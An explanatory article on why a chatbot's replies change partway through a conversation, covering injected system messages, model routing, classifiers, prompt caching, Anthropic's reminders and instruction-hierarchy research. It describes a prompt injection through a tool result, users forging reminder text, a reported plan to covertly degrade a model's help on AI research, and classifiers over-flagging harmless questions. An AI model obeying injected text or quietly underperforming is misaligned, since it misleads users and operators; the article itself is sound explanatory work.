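# Why a chatbot changes mid-conversation: injected instructions, model switches and how to tell them apart

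## What determines a chatbot's reply at each turn

A chatbot is a product built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The provider is the company that runs the model, and the operator is the company that builds the product on top of it. Often they are the same company. In a long conversation, the chatbot's replies can change in tone, caution or ability. Sometimes this happens because the provider or operator has added instructions that the user cannot see, passed the conversation to a different model, or altered the model while keeping its name. At other times the conversation itself has changed the replies, without any intervention. These changes can look alike to the user, and telling them apart starts with understanding how a chatbot produces a single reply.

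In an invented example, Dana is making soap at home for the first time and asks a chatbot for help. For the first seven turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), the chatbot is chatty. It uses her name, jokes about her plan to scent everything with lavender and suggests old yoghurt pots as moulds. In her eighth message, she asks how much lye she needs for a kilo of olive oil and whether she can keep the rest of the tub under the sink. The reply opens with "Sodium hydroxide is a hazardous substance" and doesn't include her name or any jokes. It lists precautions in stiff, complete sentences and refers her to the supplier's safety documentation, but never gives the quantity.

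The provider may have inserted a reminder about dangerous chemicals. A second, more cautious model may have written the eighth reply, or the usual model may have run with some internal adjustment. Or nobody may have interfered, and the same model may simply write more seriously about lye, which is caustic, than about harmless lavender. Dana has only one reply to go on, and it fits all of these explanations.

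### A fresh call at every turn

Although Dana sees one continuous conversation, the model handles eight separate requests. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", meaning nothing carries over from the request before. The same is true of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, states that the developer's software sends the full conversation every time. Anthropic says its coding tool, Claude Code, also re-sends its instructions, every prior message and every tool result with each new message.

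The guide for developers adds that the earlier replies in a request need not come from Claude. A developer can write them by hand. The model has no other record of the conversation, so an invented reply would affect the next one just as a real one would. For the same reason, a model that wrote none of the earlier replies can continue the conversation from the transcript.

Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so the developer sends only what is new. The earlier text still goes into the model at every turn, and OpenAI bills for it each time.

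### What the context holds

The context is all the text a model receives when it writes a reply. Dana's latest message is usually a small part of it. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or the operator, comes before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps supplies facts such as the current date and encourages certain formatting. That prompt does not apply to developers who access the model directly. The version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is thousands of words long, covers topics from medicine to party politics, and includes an instruction to use a warm tone. A chatbot's friendliness in the first seven turns may therefore come partly from an instruction, and a later instruction could override it.

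The context also contains descriptions of any tools the model can use, such as web search, and may contain notes the product keeps from earlier conversations, called memory. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 list memory as on by default for the Free, Pro and Max plans. So the model can receive quite different contexts from two people who type the same first message.

Published system prompts do not include all the text a chatbot receives. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked the model Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that its published prompt no longer mentioned. The model gave detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to extra blocks of text that the product adds depending on which features are on, such as memory, search of past chats and file creation. A model's description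 of its own context can be wrong, so the exact list may be wrong too. It is more certain that the product adds some text of this kind, because features like memory cannot work unless the model receives text about them.

The earlier turns and the newest message come after all this. Everything must fit within the context window, which OpenAI defines as the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in a single request, counting the input, the reply and any reasoning. When a conversation outgrows the window, some text has to be left out, which is one of the ordinary reasons a chatbot's replies change.

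### Roles

The model receives the context as one long text, so labels called roles have to mark where each message begins and whose it is. OpenAI's format for its open-weight gpt-oss models uses five roles, which are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The names can mislead, because the "developer" message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the "system" message holds details such as the knowledge cutoff and the reasoning effort. The effort setting is a line of text near the top of the context, so something that looks like a property of the model can be part of its input.

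A message's role also affects its priority. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, a Claude model treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, and it follows the system message when the two conflict. The model learns this ranking in training and can fail to follow it.

A label also doesn't prove who wrote the text under it. Anthropic adds one of its own reminders, meant to keep instructions in force over long conversations, to the end of the user's message. The same system prompt warns the model that users may type text inside tags and pass it off as Anthropic's.

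### Chance

A language model does not settle on a whole reply and then write it out. It computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the steps:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

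A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score z by the temperature T before converting it to a probability, so the probability is proportional to exp(z/T). At a low T the most likely token is drawn almost every time, and a higher T raises the chance of drawing another. Early draws matter a good deal because every later token depends on them. If the reply to Dana begins "Sodium hydroxide is", a stiff second sentence is much more likely than if it begins "Ooh, lye time".

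Because of this randomness, developers run a test several times before quoting a score. Most results for the model Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) are averages over five trials at default sampling settings. Dana could also repeat her question. Suppose her chatbot, left alone, answers questions like hers stiffly three times in ten. One stiff reply would then be unremarkable, but five in five fresh attempts would happen by chance only about once in 400 tries, so it would be worth looking for another cause. This calculation requires knowing the three-in-ten rate, which has to be estimated from a set of replies the chatbot gives when left alone.

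### Separating the causes

A single line of notation holds everything so far:

reply ~ P_model(reply | context)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from", and the bar means "given". The model assigns probabilities to possible replies based on the context, and sampling picks one. If the eighth reply differs in kind from the seventh and chance is not the reason, either the context or the model's computation has changed.

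An injected instruction is text that the provider or operator adds to the context during the conversation. It can be a sentence or a page long, and the same model continues to reply. Routing is the choice of which model answers a given turn. It can change the model, in which case the new model receives the transcript and assigns different probabilities to possible replies. The product may or may not display the new model's name.

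A provider can also change the computation under the same model name. It can add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that pushes its behaviour one way, or switch on an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. Either would change the replies even if the context stayed exactly the same.

A chatbot's replies can drift without any intervention, because each turn lengthens the context and the accumulated text gradually shifts what is likely to come next. The newest message also affects the reply. Dana's eighth question was her first about a corrosive chemical, so she changed the context herself at that point. Before suspecting anything hidden, she would want to know how the same model answers that question after the same seven turns with nothing added.

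Anthropic publishes a separate system prompt for each of its models, so switching models in its apps tends to change the instructions too. The Opus 5 prompt, for example, includes a passage for users who had selected Claude Fable but whose query went to Opus 5 instead. When the model and the instructions change together, a difference in tone could come from either.

### Classifiers

Products often use a classifier to decide when to intervene. A classifier is a separate automated system that labels messages or replies but does not write replies. It might, for example, give Dana's eighth message a score for hazardous chemistry. If the score passes a threshold, the product takes whatever action the provider has chosen for that label, which could be adding a reminder, calling another model or altering the current one.

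In June 2026, Anthropic changed within days how it would handle requests to its new model, Claude Fable 5, for help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original plan, which was to keep flagged requests on Fable 5 but limit the model's effectiveness through prompt changes, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the technique that produces adapters. Users would not be told, and Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected loudly, Anthropic decided to send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and to make the switch visible, as Willison (2026) reported on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. This moved the intervention from the context and the computation to the choice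 of model.

Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt lists six reminders and warnings that the model may receive when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. They include a cyber warning and an ethics reminder.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and a provider that sets a low threshold accepts more false alarms to get fewer misses. In the week of Fable 5's release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to another model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. So a classifier may have flagged a question about soap even though the question is harmless, and the settings may be different if the user asks it again next week.

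### The prompt cache

The whole conversation is sent to the model at every turn, and the model must process the entire context before it can produce the first token of a reply. To avoid repeating all of that computation, providers store the results for a while in a prompt cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the system loads the stored results and computes only what follows. This saves time and money, and the model still works from the full context.

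The match must be exact from the beginning of the request. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order of a Claude request as tool descriptions, then system prompt, then messages. Changing one word of the system prompt makes the stored results unusable for the system prompt and every message after it, but adding text at the end leaves everything before it reusable. Providers and operators therefore have a financial reason to put a new instruction late in the conversation and leave the original system prompt alone. Willison noticed that the current date, which changes daily, appears only a few lines from the end of Fable 5.1's published prompt, and thought caching was a sensible reason for putting it there.

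Each model has its own cache. After a switch, the new model has to process the whole conversation from the start, even though the words are identical, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users to expect one slower and more expensive turn. A pause at the eighth reply could therefore be a sign of a switch, but it is weak evidence because the cache expires by default five minutes after its last use. Dana could get the same delay by taking a longer break than that.

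The cost of switching models depends mostly on the length of the conversation. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges developers $4 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. If Dana's conversation and the instructions around it total 10,000 tokens, processing them afresh costs 4 cents, compared with 0.2 cents from the cache, so there is little financial reason to avoid switching. In a 500,000-token coding session, each switch means paying $2 instead of 10 cents.

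## Adding an instruction during a conversation

The provider or operator of Dana's chatbot can add text to the context in four places: the system prompt, Dana's own message, a separate system message after hers, and the result of a tool such as web search. The same model keeps answering in every case. Models give some of these places more weight than others, and some cost far more to use, so the operator's choice affects how strongly the replies change and for how long.

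### Where new text can enter

Editing the system prompt is the simplest method. Each request carries the full context, so the operator's software can send one system prompt with Dana's seventh message and a different one with her eighth. The model does not receive the old version, so it processes seven jokey replies under a prompt that may now require a formal tone, and it treats the new prompt as having the operator's full authority. Dana would be unlikely to see the edit. Anthropic publishes prompts for its own apps, but only one version for each current model, which applies to some chats with web search off.

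An edit so early in the context makes the prompt cache useless for the rest of the conversation, so it costs the operator about as much as switching models. In Managed Agents, one of Anthropic's products for developers, an agent's system prompt cannot change during a session, so a sudden change in the agent's behavior must have another cause.

OpenAI's developer interface makes this kind of replacement routine. With each request, a developer can send a field called "instructions", which OpenAI's *Compact a response* defines as a system or developer message inserted into the model's context. These instructions do not carry over to the next response, so the developer has to send them again each time and can easily change them. A developer message in the first input lasts longer, because it stays in the history when later requests build on it, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*. An answer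 in the OpenAI developer forum thread *About System Message on Response API* says the "instructions" text goes at the very start of the context, ahead of the stored messages. Another, in *Conversation api with changing system prompt*, warns that changing this text can lose the cache discount. Forum answers are weaker evidence than documentation, but a cache that matches text from the beginning would behave this way.

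Attaching text to the end of the user's message avoids the cost, because everything before it stays the same. The app can show Dana only what she typed and send the model a longer version. Claude generally follows instructions in user messages, but it treats them as the end user's, so the added text doesn't carry the operator's authority. If Dana writes "skip the warnings" and the operator's software adds "include the warnings" to the same message, the role label gives Claude no reason to prefer the operator's instruction.

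Anthropic describes its own reminders in the system prompt, where it instructs Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder when relevant. This gives the reminder the system prompt's authority even though it appears in the user's message. Another operator could do the same, but users might imitate the reminder's format.

A separate system message placed after the user's message carries the operator's authority and costs little because it is added at the end. The user cannot find it by inspecting the model's output. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages*, the documentation for using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, states that these messages do not appear in the response and that the model does not echo them. The operator's software has a copy because it wrote the message, and the operator decides whether to show it to the user.

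A tool result is the worst place for an operator to put an instruction. When a chatbot searches the web, the pages it finds enter the context, and anyone can write a web page. Anthropic therefore has developers keep outside text in tool results and out of system messages, where Claude would treat it as coming from the operator. It also trains some of its models specifically to resist instructions in tool results, but the training can fail. If Dana's chatbot read a soap supplier's page with a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier, its next reply might change abruptly even though neither the provider nor the operator had intervened. Hiding an instruction this way is called a prompt injection attack. A tool result leaves the earlier part of the cache intact. Some products let the user open the pages the chatbot found, so this is the one entry point a user may be able to check directly.

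OpenAI also ranks instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives each instruction an authority level and has the model put higher levels first when instructions conflict. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, contains some rules that neither developers nor users can override, and defaults that they can. For example, a request to be roasted generally overrides the default against abuse, but a request for help making a bomb cannot override the fixed rule against it. So an operator's added instruction could plausibly make an OpenAI model curt or playful from one turn to the next, but it should not be able to remove a fixed rule. If a chatbot suddenly ignores one, that change needs another explanation.

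### Anthropic's mid-conversation system messages

Anthropic introduced the separate system message with Claude Opus 4.8. According to AWS, developers could previously supply system instructions only in the main system prompt. The feature works on Opus 4.8 and a range of newer Claude models. Using it with an unsupported model returns an error, so operators of older models have to use one of the other entry points.

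A request to Claude contains a list of messages, each with a role. To add an instruction, the developer's software inserts a message with the role "system" at the point where the instruction should start to apply. This message must come directly after a user message, or after a reply that ends in the result of a tool running on Anthropic's servers. It must also be the last message in the list or come directly before one of the model's replies. It cannot come between the model's request for a tool and the tool's result.

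In an ordinary chat, these rules put the injected line between the user's message and the model's reply. The operator's software can therefore read Dana's eighth message, or have a classifier score it, before deciding what to add. The added line is also the last thing the model reads before it replies.

If two system instructions conflict, the later one takes precedence. A mid-conversation message also takes precedence over the main system prompt for the turns that follow it. Suppose the main prompt sets a warm, chatty tone and a line added after Dana's eighth message instructs Claude to give formal safety information. Both are in the context, and Anthropic trains Claude to follow the later one. The main system prompt stays the same, so comparing it before and after the change would show no difference.

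Many of these insertions have nothing to do with safety. Anthropic suggests using them when a file has changed, the user has switched a setting or the remaining token budget has fallen below a threshold. In one of its examples, the operator of a code-review assistant adds a requirement partway through the session that every suggestion include type annotations. To a user who couldn't see that instruction, the assistant would suddenly seem fussier.

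The added text may be the user's own. If someone types a new request while Claude is still running tools for the last one, the operator can pass it on as a system message stating that the user sent it. Claude can include the request in the work it is already doing. Anthropic advises against this on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which may mistake a system message right after a tool result for an attack and ignore it. On those models, the user's words should go in the user message, after the tool result. Software that works with one Claude model could therefore lose a user's request with another.

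### How long the added text lasts

A setting called clear_at controls whether the model keeps receiving the added text. The default, "never", keeps the message in the context on every later request that includes it. The other value, "next_user_message", makes the text available only until another user message follows. This second option is in beta, and developers have to request it explicitly.

In an invented continuation of Dana's conversation, the operator adds a line after her question about lye. The request at turn 8 then ends with the first four messages below. The chatbot replies, and at turn 9 Dana asks whether she can replace half the olive oil with coconut oil.

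| Message | Role | In the context at turn 8 | At turn 9, set to "never" | At turn 9, set to "next_user_message" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana's question about moulds | User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The chatty reply about yoghurt pots | Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Dana's question about lye | User | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **4. INJECTED: a line asking for formal safety information first** | **System** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |
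| 5. The stiff reply about sodium hydroxide | Assistant | Not yet written | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Dana's question about coconut oil | User | Not yet sent | Yes | Yes |

Under "never", the instruction applies to the reply about coconut oil as well as the one about lye. Under "next_user_message", the instruction is gone, but the stiff reply it produced is still in the context. Earlier replies influence later ones, so the chatbot may not fully return to its old tone at turn 9.

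The cleared line stays in the operator's list of messages, but the model no longer receives its text. Anthropic keeps the line because deleting an old message would change the history and break the cache from that point on. On its recent models, a deletion would also invalidate later thinking blocks, the stored records of the model's reasoning that the software sends back on later turns, because those blocks are valid only if the conversation before them is unchanged.

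This can mislead someone who audits the conversation afterwards. The saved list for turn 9 contains the injected line under both settings, so its presence does not prove that the model read it at that turn. The auditor has to check the clear_at value and whether a user message follows the injected line.

"One turn" is also ambiguous when the chatbot uses tools. A single turn for Dana can involve several requests. The model might call a search tool, receive the results, search again and then write its answer. If the operator's own software runs the tools, each batch of results goes back to Claude in a message with the user role, which Anthropic counts as a user message. A line set to disappear at the next user message could therefore be gone before the model writes Dana's answer. Operators who want a reminder to apply throughout the turn add a fresh copy after each batch of results, and the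 model receives only the newest copy.

### Withdrawing a tool or changing the effort

A mid-conversation system message can change the chatbot's tools as well as its instructions. Tool descriptions come first in a request to Claude, so editing them invalidates the entire cache. Anthropic's workaround, also in beta, is for the developer to list all the tools at the start and then use a system message to withdraw one or make it available from that point onward. In Anthropic's example, the developer declares a weather tool and withdraws it after the user's first message. A newer version, dated 15 September 2026, also lets developers define a new tool partway through.

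When an operator removes a tool, the chatbot can seem to the user like a less capable model. If Dana's chatbot found three lye suppliers with current prices at turn 5 but can offer only general advice about suppliers at turn 9, the operator may have removed web search. The chatbot's tone and general knowledge would probably stay much the same, which would be surprising if a weaker model had taken over. A tool change cannot use the one-turn setting, so the tool stays unavailable until another system message restores it.

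The same kind of message can change the effort level, a setting for how much work the model puts into a reply. The message doesn't have to contain any text, so replies might become shorter or less careful from one turn to the next without a new instruction in the context. As with a withdrawn tool, the change cannot expire by itself at the next user message.

### Reminders in consumer chatbots

Developers choose when to use the messages described so far, but Anthropic also sends Claude reminders automatically in its own apps. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, Anthropic names four reminders (ethics_reminder, image_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder) and two warnings (cyber_warning and system_warning). The same six names appear in the prompts it published for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5 on 9 November, so the list is fairly stable. An undated copy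 of the Sonnet 4.5 prompt (*claude-sonnet-4.5*) on Δ Prompts, a website that tracks changes in such texts, lists five names and describes the long-conversation reminder separately.

A classifier or some other condition can trigger a reminder. The prompts don't specify the other condition, but plausible examples are the length of the conversation or the presence of an image. Both would fit names on the list, and neither requires judging what the user means.

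The April prompt says that the user's message triggers the classifier. The September and November prompts for the newer models say only that a classifier fires, not what it reads. This change probably doesn't mean that a reminder might also respond to the chatbot's own replies, because the newer prompts are more concise in general and the prompt that Anthropic published for Haiku 4.5 on 9 November keeps the longer wording.

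The prompts give a purpose only for the long-conversation reminder, which is to keep earlier instructions in force. They name the other five but don't include their text. Presumably an ip_reminder concerns intellectual property and a cyber_warning concerns hacking, but system_warning could cover almost anything. If Dana's chatbot were Claude, none of the names would obviously match a question about lye, though the ethics reminder or some form of system warning might apply. The published list therefore makes it credible that a Claude app adds text mid-conversation, but it doesn't show that the app did so in response to her question.

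All the prompts state that Anthropic will never send a reminder that reduces Claude's restrictions. If the company keeps to this, a reminder could explain why Claude became more cautious partway through a conversation, but not why it became more permissive. In that case, a screenshot of a supposed Anthropic reminder lifting a restriction is more likely to show text that a user typed.

OpenAI's guides to "instructions" and developer messages cover what developers can insert through its interface. They show that inserting text between turns is technically easy, but they do not explain whether or when OpenAI itself does this in ChatGPT, or what it may add.

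### The expected timing

The effect of an injected instruction should begin abruptly, because the instruction is either in the context or not. If the operator adds a line at turn 8, the first reply it can affect is reply 8. A single insertion is therefore a poor explanation for a tone that gets slightly colder with each of thirty replies.

How long the change lasts depends on how the operator added the text. An ordinary mid-conversation system message remains in the context, so the change should persist at turns 9, 10 and 11, even if Dana goes back to talking about lavender. It should end only when the operator sends a contrary instruction or the text drops out of the context. With the one-turn setting, the change should largely disappear at turn 9, though the stiff reply still in the transcript may influence later replies. OpenAI's "instructions" field can produce either pattern, depending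 on whether the developer sends the same text again.

Automatic reminders can come and go. A classifier that detects hazardous chemicals may trigger a reminder at turn 8, not at turn 9 while Dana discusses scents, and again at turn 10 when she returns to lye. A reminder triggered by the conversation's length would probably recur at every turn past the threshold, and so would look permanent. Timing also depends on whether the product keeps old reminders in the conversation. Anthropic's prompts state that it adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's message, but not whether the text stays there on later turns. Removing it would mean reprocessing the conversation from that message on, so there is some financial reason to leave it.

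Some operators repeat instructions on a schedule. For a mode that gives Claude standing permission to use an expensive feature, Anthropic suggests a system message when the mode starts, a short refresher every several turns and a notice when it ends. The behaviour would then start suddenly, last for a while and stop suddenly, possibly because the user had changed a setting and forgotten.

Dana can use these patterns to choose her ninth message. If she asks about lye again and gets another stiff reply, she learns little, since a persistent instruction, a classifier triggered by the word and a model that normally answers cautiously about lye would all produce one. She would learn more by asking about lavender. A chatty answer would be evidence against a persistent instruction, but would fit a one-turn reminder or no intervention at all. A stiff answer would make it less likely that the change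 of subject explains turn 8, but would fit either a persistent instruction or a lasting switch to a second model.

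## Why an added instruction changes the reply, and when it fails to

If the operator of Dana's chatbot added an instruction before the eighth reply to give formal safety information, the model stayed the same. The instruction could affect the reply only by changing which words were likely to come next. A single instruction can be very effective, but a model may also give it little weight, apply it where it doesn't belong or treat it as a trick.

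### How a short line changes a whole reply

A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text. Before producing a token, it scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights. Tokens with larger weights have more influence on the next token. Because the weights add up to 1, any weight given to the injected line leaves less for the system prompt, the jokes about lavender and Dana's question.

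*A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) gives a way to express the effect as a number. It scores the same reply under two contexts that differ in a rule, keeping the earlier words of the reply identical in both. For an injected line, the shift at token t of the reply y would be

δₜ = log P(yₜ | context with the line, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ | context without it, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

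The sum of the shifts over all the tokens is the change in the log-probability of the whole reply.

Suppose each word is one token, and take some invented figures. Without the line, "Sodium" has a 5% chance of opening the reply. With it, the chance is 60%, or 12 times as high. After "Sodium hydroxide is a", the line raises the chance of "hazardous" from 40% to 80%. If the chances of the other words stay the same, the whole sentence is 24 times as likely with the line as without it. Most of that increase comes from the first word, because a stiff opening makes a stiff continuation likely even without the line.

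### Whether a late instruction has more effect

If the model gave every token equal weight, a 20-token instruction would get 1% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 0.1% in a context of 20,000, wherever it appeared. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how a prompt's influence fades in small trained models. Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text and compared the model's internal states as the text went on. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in most layers. At α = 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains when t grows tenfold.

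Training can also make attention give more weight to recent text. In Pythia-160m, the smallest model in the study, the first layer developed this bias between training steps 1,000 and 4,000. An instruction at the end of the context therefore has an advantage over the same instruction at the start. Repeating an old instruction helps simply because more tokens then carry it.

Xiang also tested whether attention causes a model to follow an instruction. The test increased a small chat model's attention to a system prompt that required answers only in French, and the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. The largest model in these tests has 1.5 billion parameters, so the results support the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial chatbot.

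Larger models do respond to reminders. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting rule, such as ending with a set phrase, along with another task. DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the rule 72% of the time when it also had five maths problems to solve. When the prompt put the rule under a heading marked important and ended with a reminder, the model followed it every time. The revised prompt also dropped a writing task, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to the reminder.

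Experiments that vary the position more directly give mixed results. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) put the same block of 160 rules either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. With the rules in the user's message, Claude Haiku followed 6.6 percentage points more of them, Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with the same instructions ranged from 26% in a tool description to 65% when they were repeated, but the content of an instruction explained four times as much of the variation as its position. Moving a rule to the end of the context may therefore strengthen its effect, but that depends on the model and even more on the rule.

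### Which instruction wins a conflict

Dana's chatbot may have to choose between the operator's instruction and her request. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to put system instructions above user instructions, and user instructions above text from tools. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used a Claude model to rewrite half of the user prompts so that they conflicted with the system prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for following the system prompt while still helping with the parts of the request that didn't conflict. This kind of training makes the model's output probabilities depend on the role label as well as on the words under it.

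Models differ widely in how often they follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. One instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. The share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models, although every model followed either instruction at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict.

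Some of this could come from a preference for whichever instruction appears first, so the researchers also put both instructions in the user's message. Compared with that arrangement, labeling an instruction as a system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama-3.1-8B 29 points less often. An operator using that Llama model might do better to put a new rule in the user's message.

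The conflict registered in the Llama model's internal activity just before the reply. From that activity, Balp-Straffon and colleagues could predict which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the conflict alone. On four of the conflicts, they raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by pushing that activity in a chosen direction. All these tests were single-turn, and they covered format and style, so a conflict over safety could turn out differently.

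*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) covered more kinds of conflict, with 2,323 scenarios and 32 model configurations. In some scenarios, the user asked for something the system prompt ruled out. In others, a tool result contained a hidden instruction that conflicted with the user's request. The table gives the share of replies that followed the higher-ranking instruction.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
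|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Mean of all 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Newer models have since replaced several of these, so the range of scores is more informative than any one score. Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models followed system-prompt limits on topic and stance 93.8% of the time on average, but followed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time.

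Wording also made a large difference. In the conflicts McCauley and colleagues used for this comparison, models followed a plainly stated system rule 78.3% of the time. This rose to 93.2% when added clauses told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. A reminder could therefore change a chatbot's replies just by stating an old rule more firmly. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models respond more to cues such as authority and expertise than to formal marks of priority.

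Models may fail to rank the system prompt above the user partly because of how developers grade replies. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judge models, which are language models that compare or score other models' replies. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the judges often preferred the reply that obeyed the user. A developer who used such a judge in training would reward the model for ranking the user above the system prompt.

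### Earlier replies keep the new manner going

The stiff reply about lye can affect the reply about coconut oil even after the operator's line has gone, because models tend to continue what is already in the conversation. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) describes a case in which the probability of a value in a calculation rose from 16% to 99.99% when the model restated it. The model was copying its own earlier text, so the higher probability didn't mean the calculation was more reliable.

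Xiang's study tested what lasts in this way. Small models wrote freely after different prompts, and a simple statistical method was used to identify the starting prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the method could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, because the prompt had set the language of the first words and the later words continued in it. It could no longer detect the prompt's genre or small details. This is some evidence that not every change of manner sustains itself, although the method only counted words in stretches of 8 or 32 tokens and could easily have missed a difference in tone.

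One can test how much a particular reply matters by changing it and running the rest of the conversation again. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) does this with a method called Turn Surgery, which edits one of the model's replies at a time and replays the user's recorded messages. In Dana's case, one would replace the stiff reply with a chatty one and ask about coconut oil again.

A model's earlier replies have a limited influence on its later ones. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the model's earlier replies from real conversations and found that the quality of later answers often stayed about the same. Many follow-up questions contained enough information for the model to answer without those replies. In multi-turn maths problems, removing them even recovered some of the lost performance. However, the study rated only the quality of answers, which can stay the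 same even if their tone changes.

Once the added line was gone, Dana's chatbot would probably go most of the way back to its old manner, because the context would hold seven chatty replies and only one stiff one. If the line had stayed for twenty turns, most of the replies in the context would be stiff, and the chatbot would probably change back more slowly.

A system prompt can also contain rules that make a change last. Under the Fable 5.1 prompt that Willison examined, Claude must refuse to reproduce song lyrics and keep refusing reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 requires extreme caution with all later requests once Claude has refused something for child-safety reasons, and recommends shorter replies if a conversation "feels risky or off". Under any of these rules, a chatbot could become guarded or brief at one turn and stay that way, even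 though nobody had injected anything into the context.

### Claude's long-conversation reminder

The best-known example of an injected instruction changing a chatbot's manner is the long-conversation reminder in Anthropic's Claude apps. In the system prompts it published for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in autumn 2025, Anthropic explained that Claude "may forget its instructions over long conversations". This is plausible, because Xiang measured a prompt's direct influence and found that it fades as text accumulates.

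The reminder added instructions as well as repeating existing ones. *The Long Conversation Problem*, an undated critical article by Fitzgerald in UX Magazine, quotes passages that users found in Claude's visible reasoning. These instruct Claude to stop opening its replies with praise, evaluate the user's theories critically, give honest feedback even when it is unwelcome, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis. The passage on mental health matches the published Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 prompts word for word, which suggests that the quotations are accurate. The other three passages have no equivalent in those prompts, so if both models received this text, it gave them new rules about tone partway through the conversation.

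Users reported the change one would expect from such a text. According to Fitzgerald, Claude went from an enthusiastic collaborator to a distant critic. One user he quotes said every long conversation eventually became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. Fitzgerald also objects that the reminder appeared regardless of the subject or the user's expertise, and that reading it made people feel watched and suspected of mental illness.

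These reports are credible as accounts of what people experienced, and the reminder's text readily explains why Claude would become less warm. But they don't measure how large or common the change was. Fitzgerald does not compare the conversations with versions continued without the reminder, and people who had a bad experience were more likely to write about it. Long conversations can also change a model's behaviour without any reminder. Mittal's experiment shows that a reminder can restore compliance with a formatting rule, but it did not test warmth, criticism or the effect on users.

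Fitzgerald wants Anthropic to remove the reminder and build such safeguards into training, where users would not see them. That might spare users from reading suspicious-sounding instructions, but it would also remove the text that let them identify why the chatbot changed.

Anthropic's published prompts later addressed one of the complaints. Its *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026), dated 18 January, adds a statement to the mental health passage that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. By November 2026, the Opus 5 prompt also included instructions for Claude to raise such concerns kindly and not to audit the conversation in its reply. Anthropic does not say there whether it made these changes because of the criticism.

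The reminder is still on Anthropic's list, but the published prompts don't include its text, so it's unclear whether it still contains the rules on praise and criticism. Codependent AI's *The truth about long conversation reminders*, a user blog written in the voice of a chatbot, claims that many people began receiving the reminders again after Anthropic updated its policies. That is weak evidence, and nothing in the published prompts suggests the reminders had stopped.

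### How added instructions fail

An operator's instruction outranks the user's, but Anthropic also trains Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even in a system message. Anthropic advises developers to state what has changed and let Claude act on it, because a command such as "ignore what the user said" is less effective. If Dana's operator added a line telling Claude not to answer her question about lye, Claude might still give the quantity. Claude would be more likely to follow a line saying that the shop's policy is to put safety information first.

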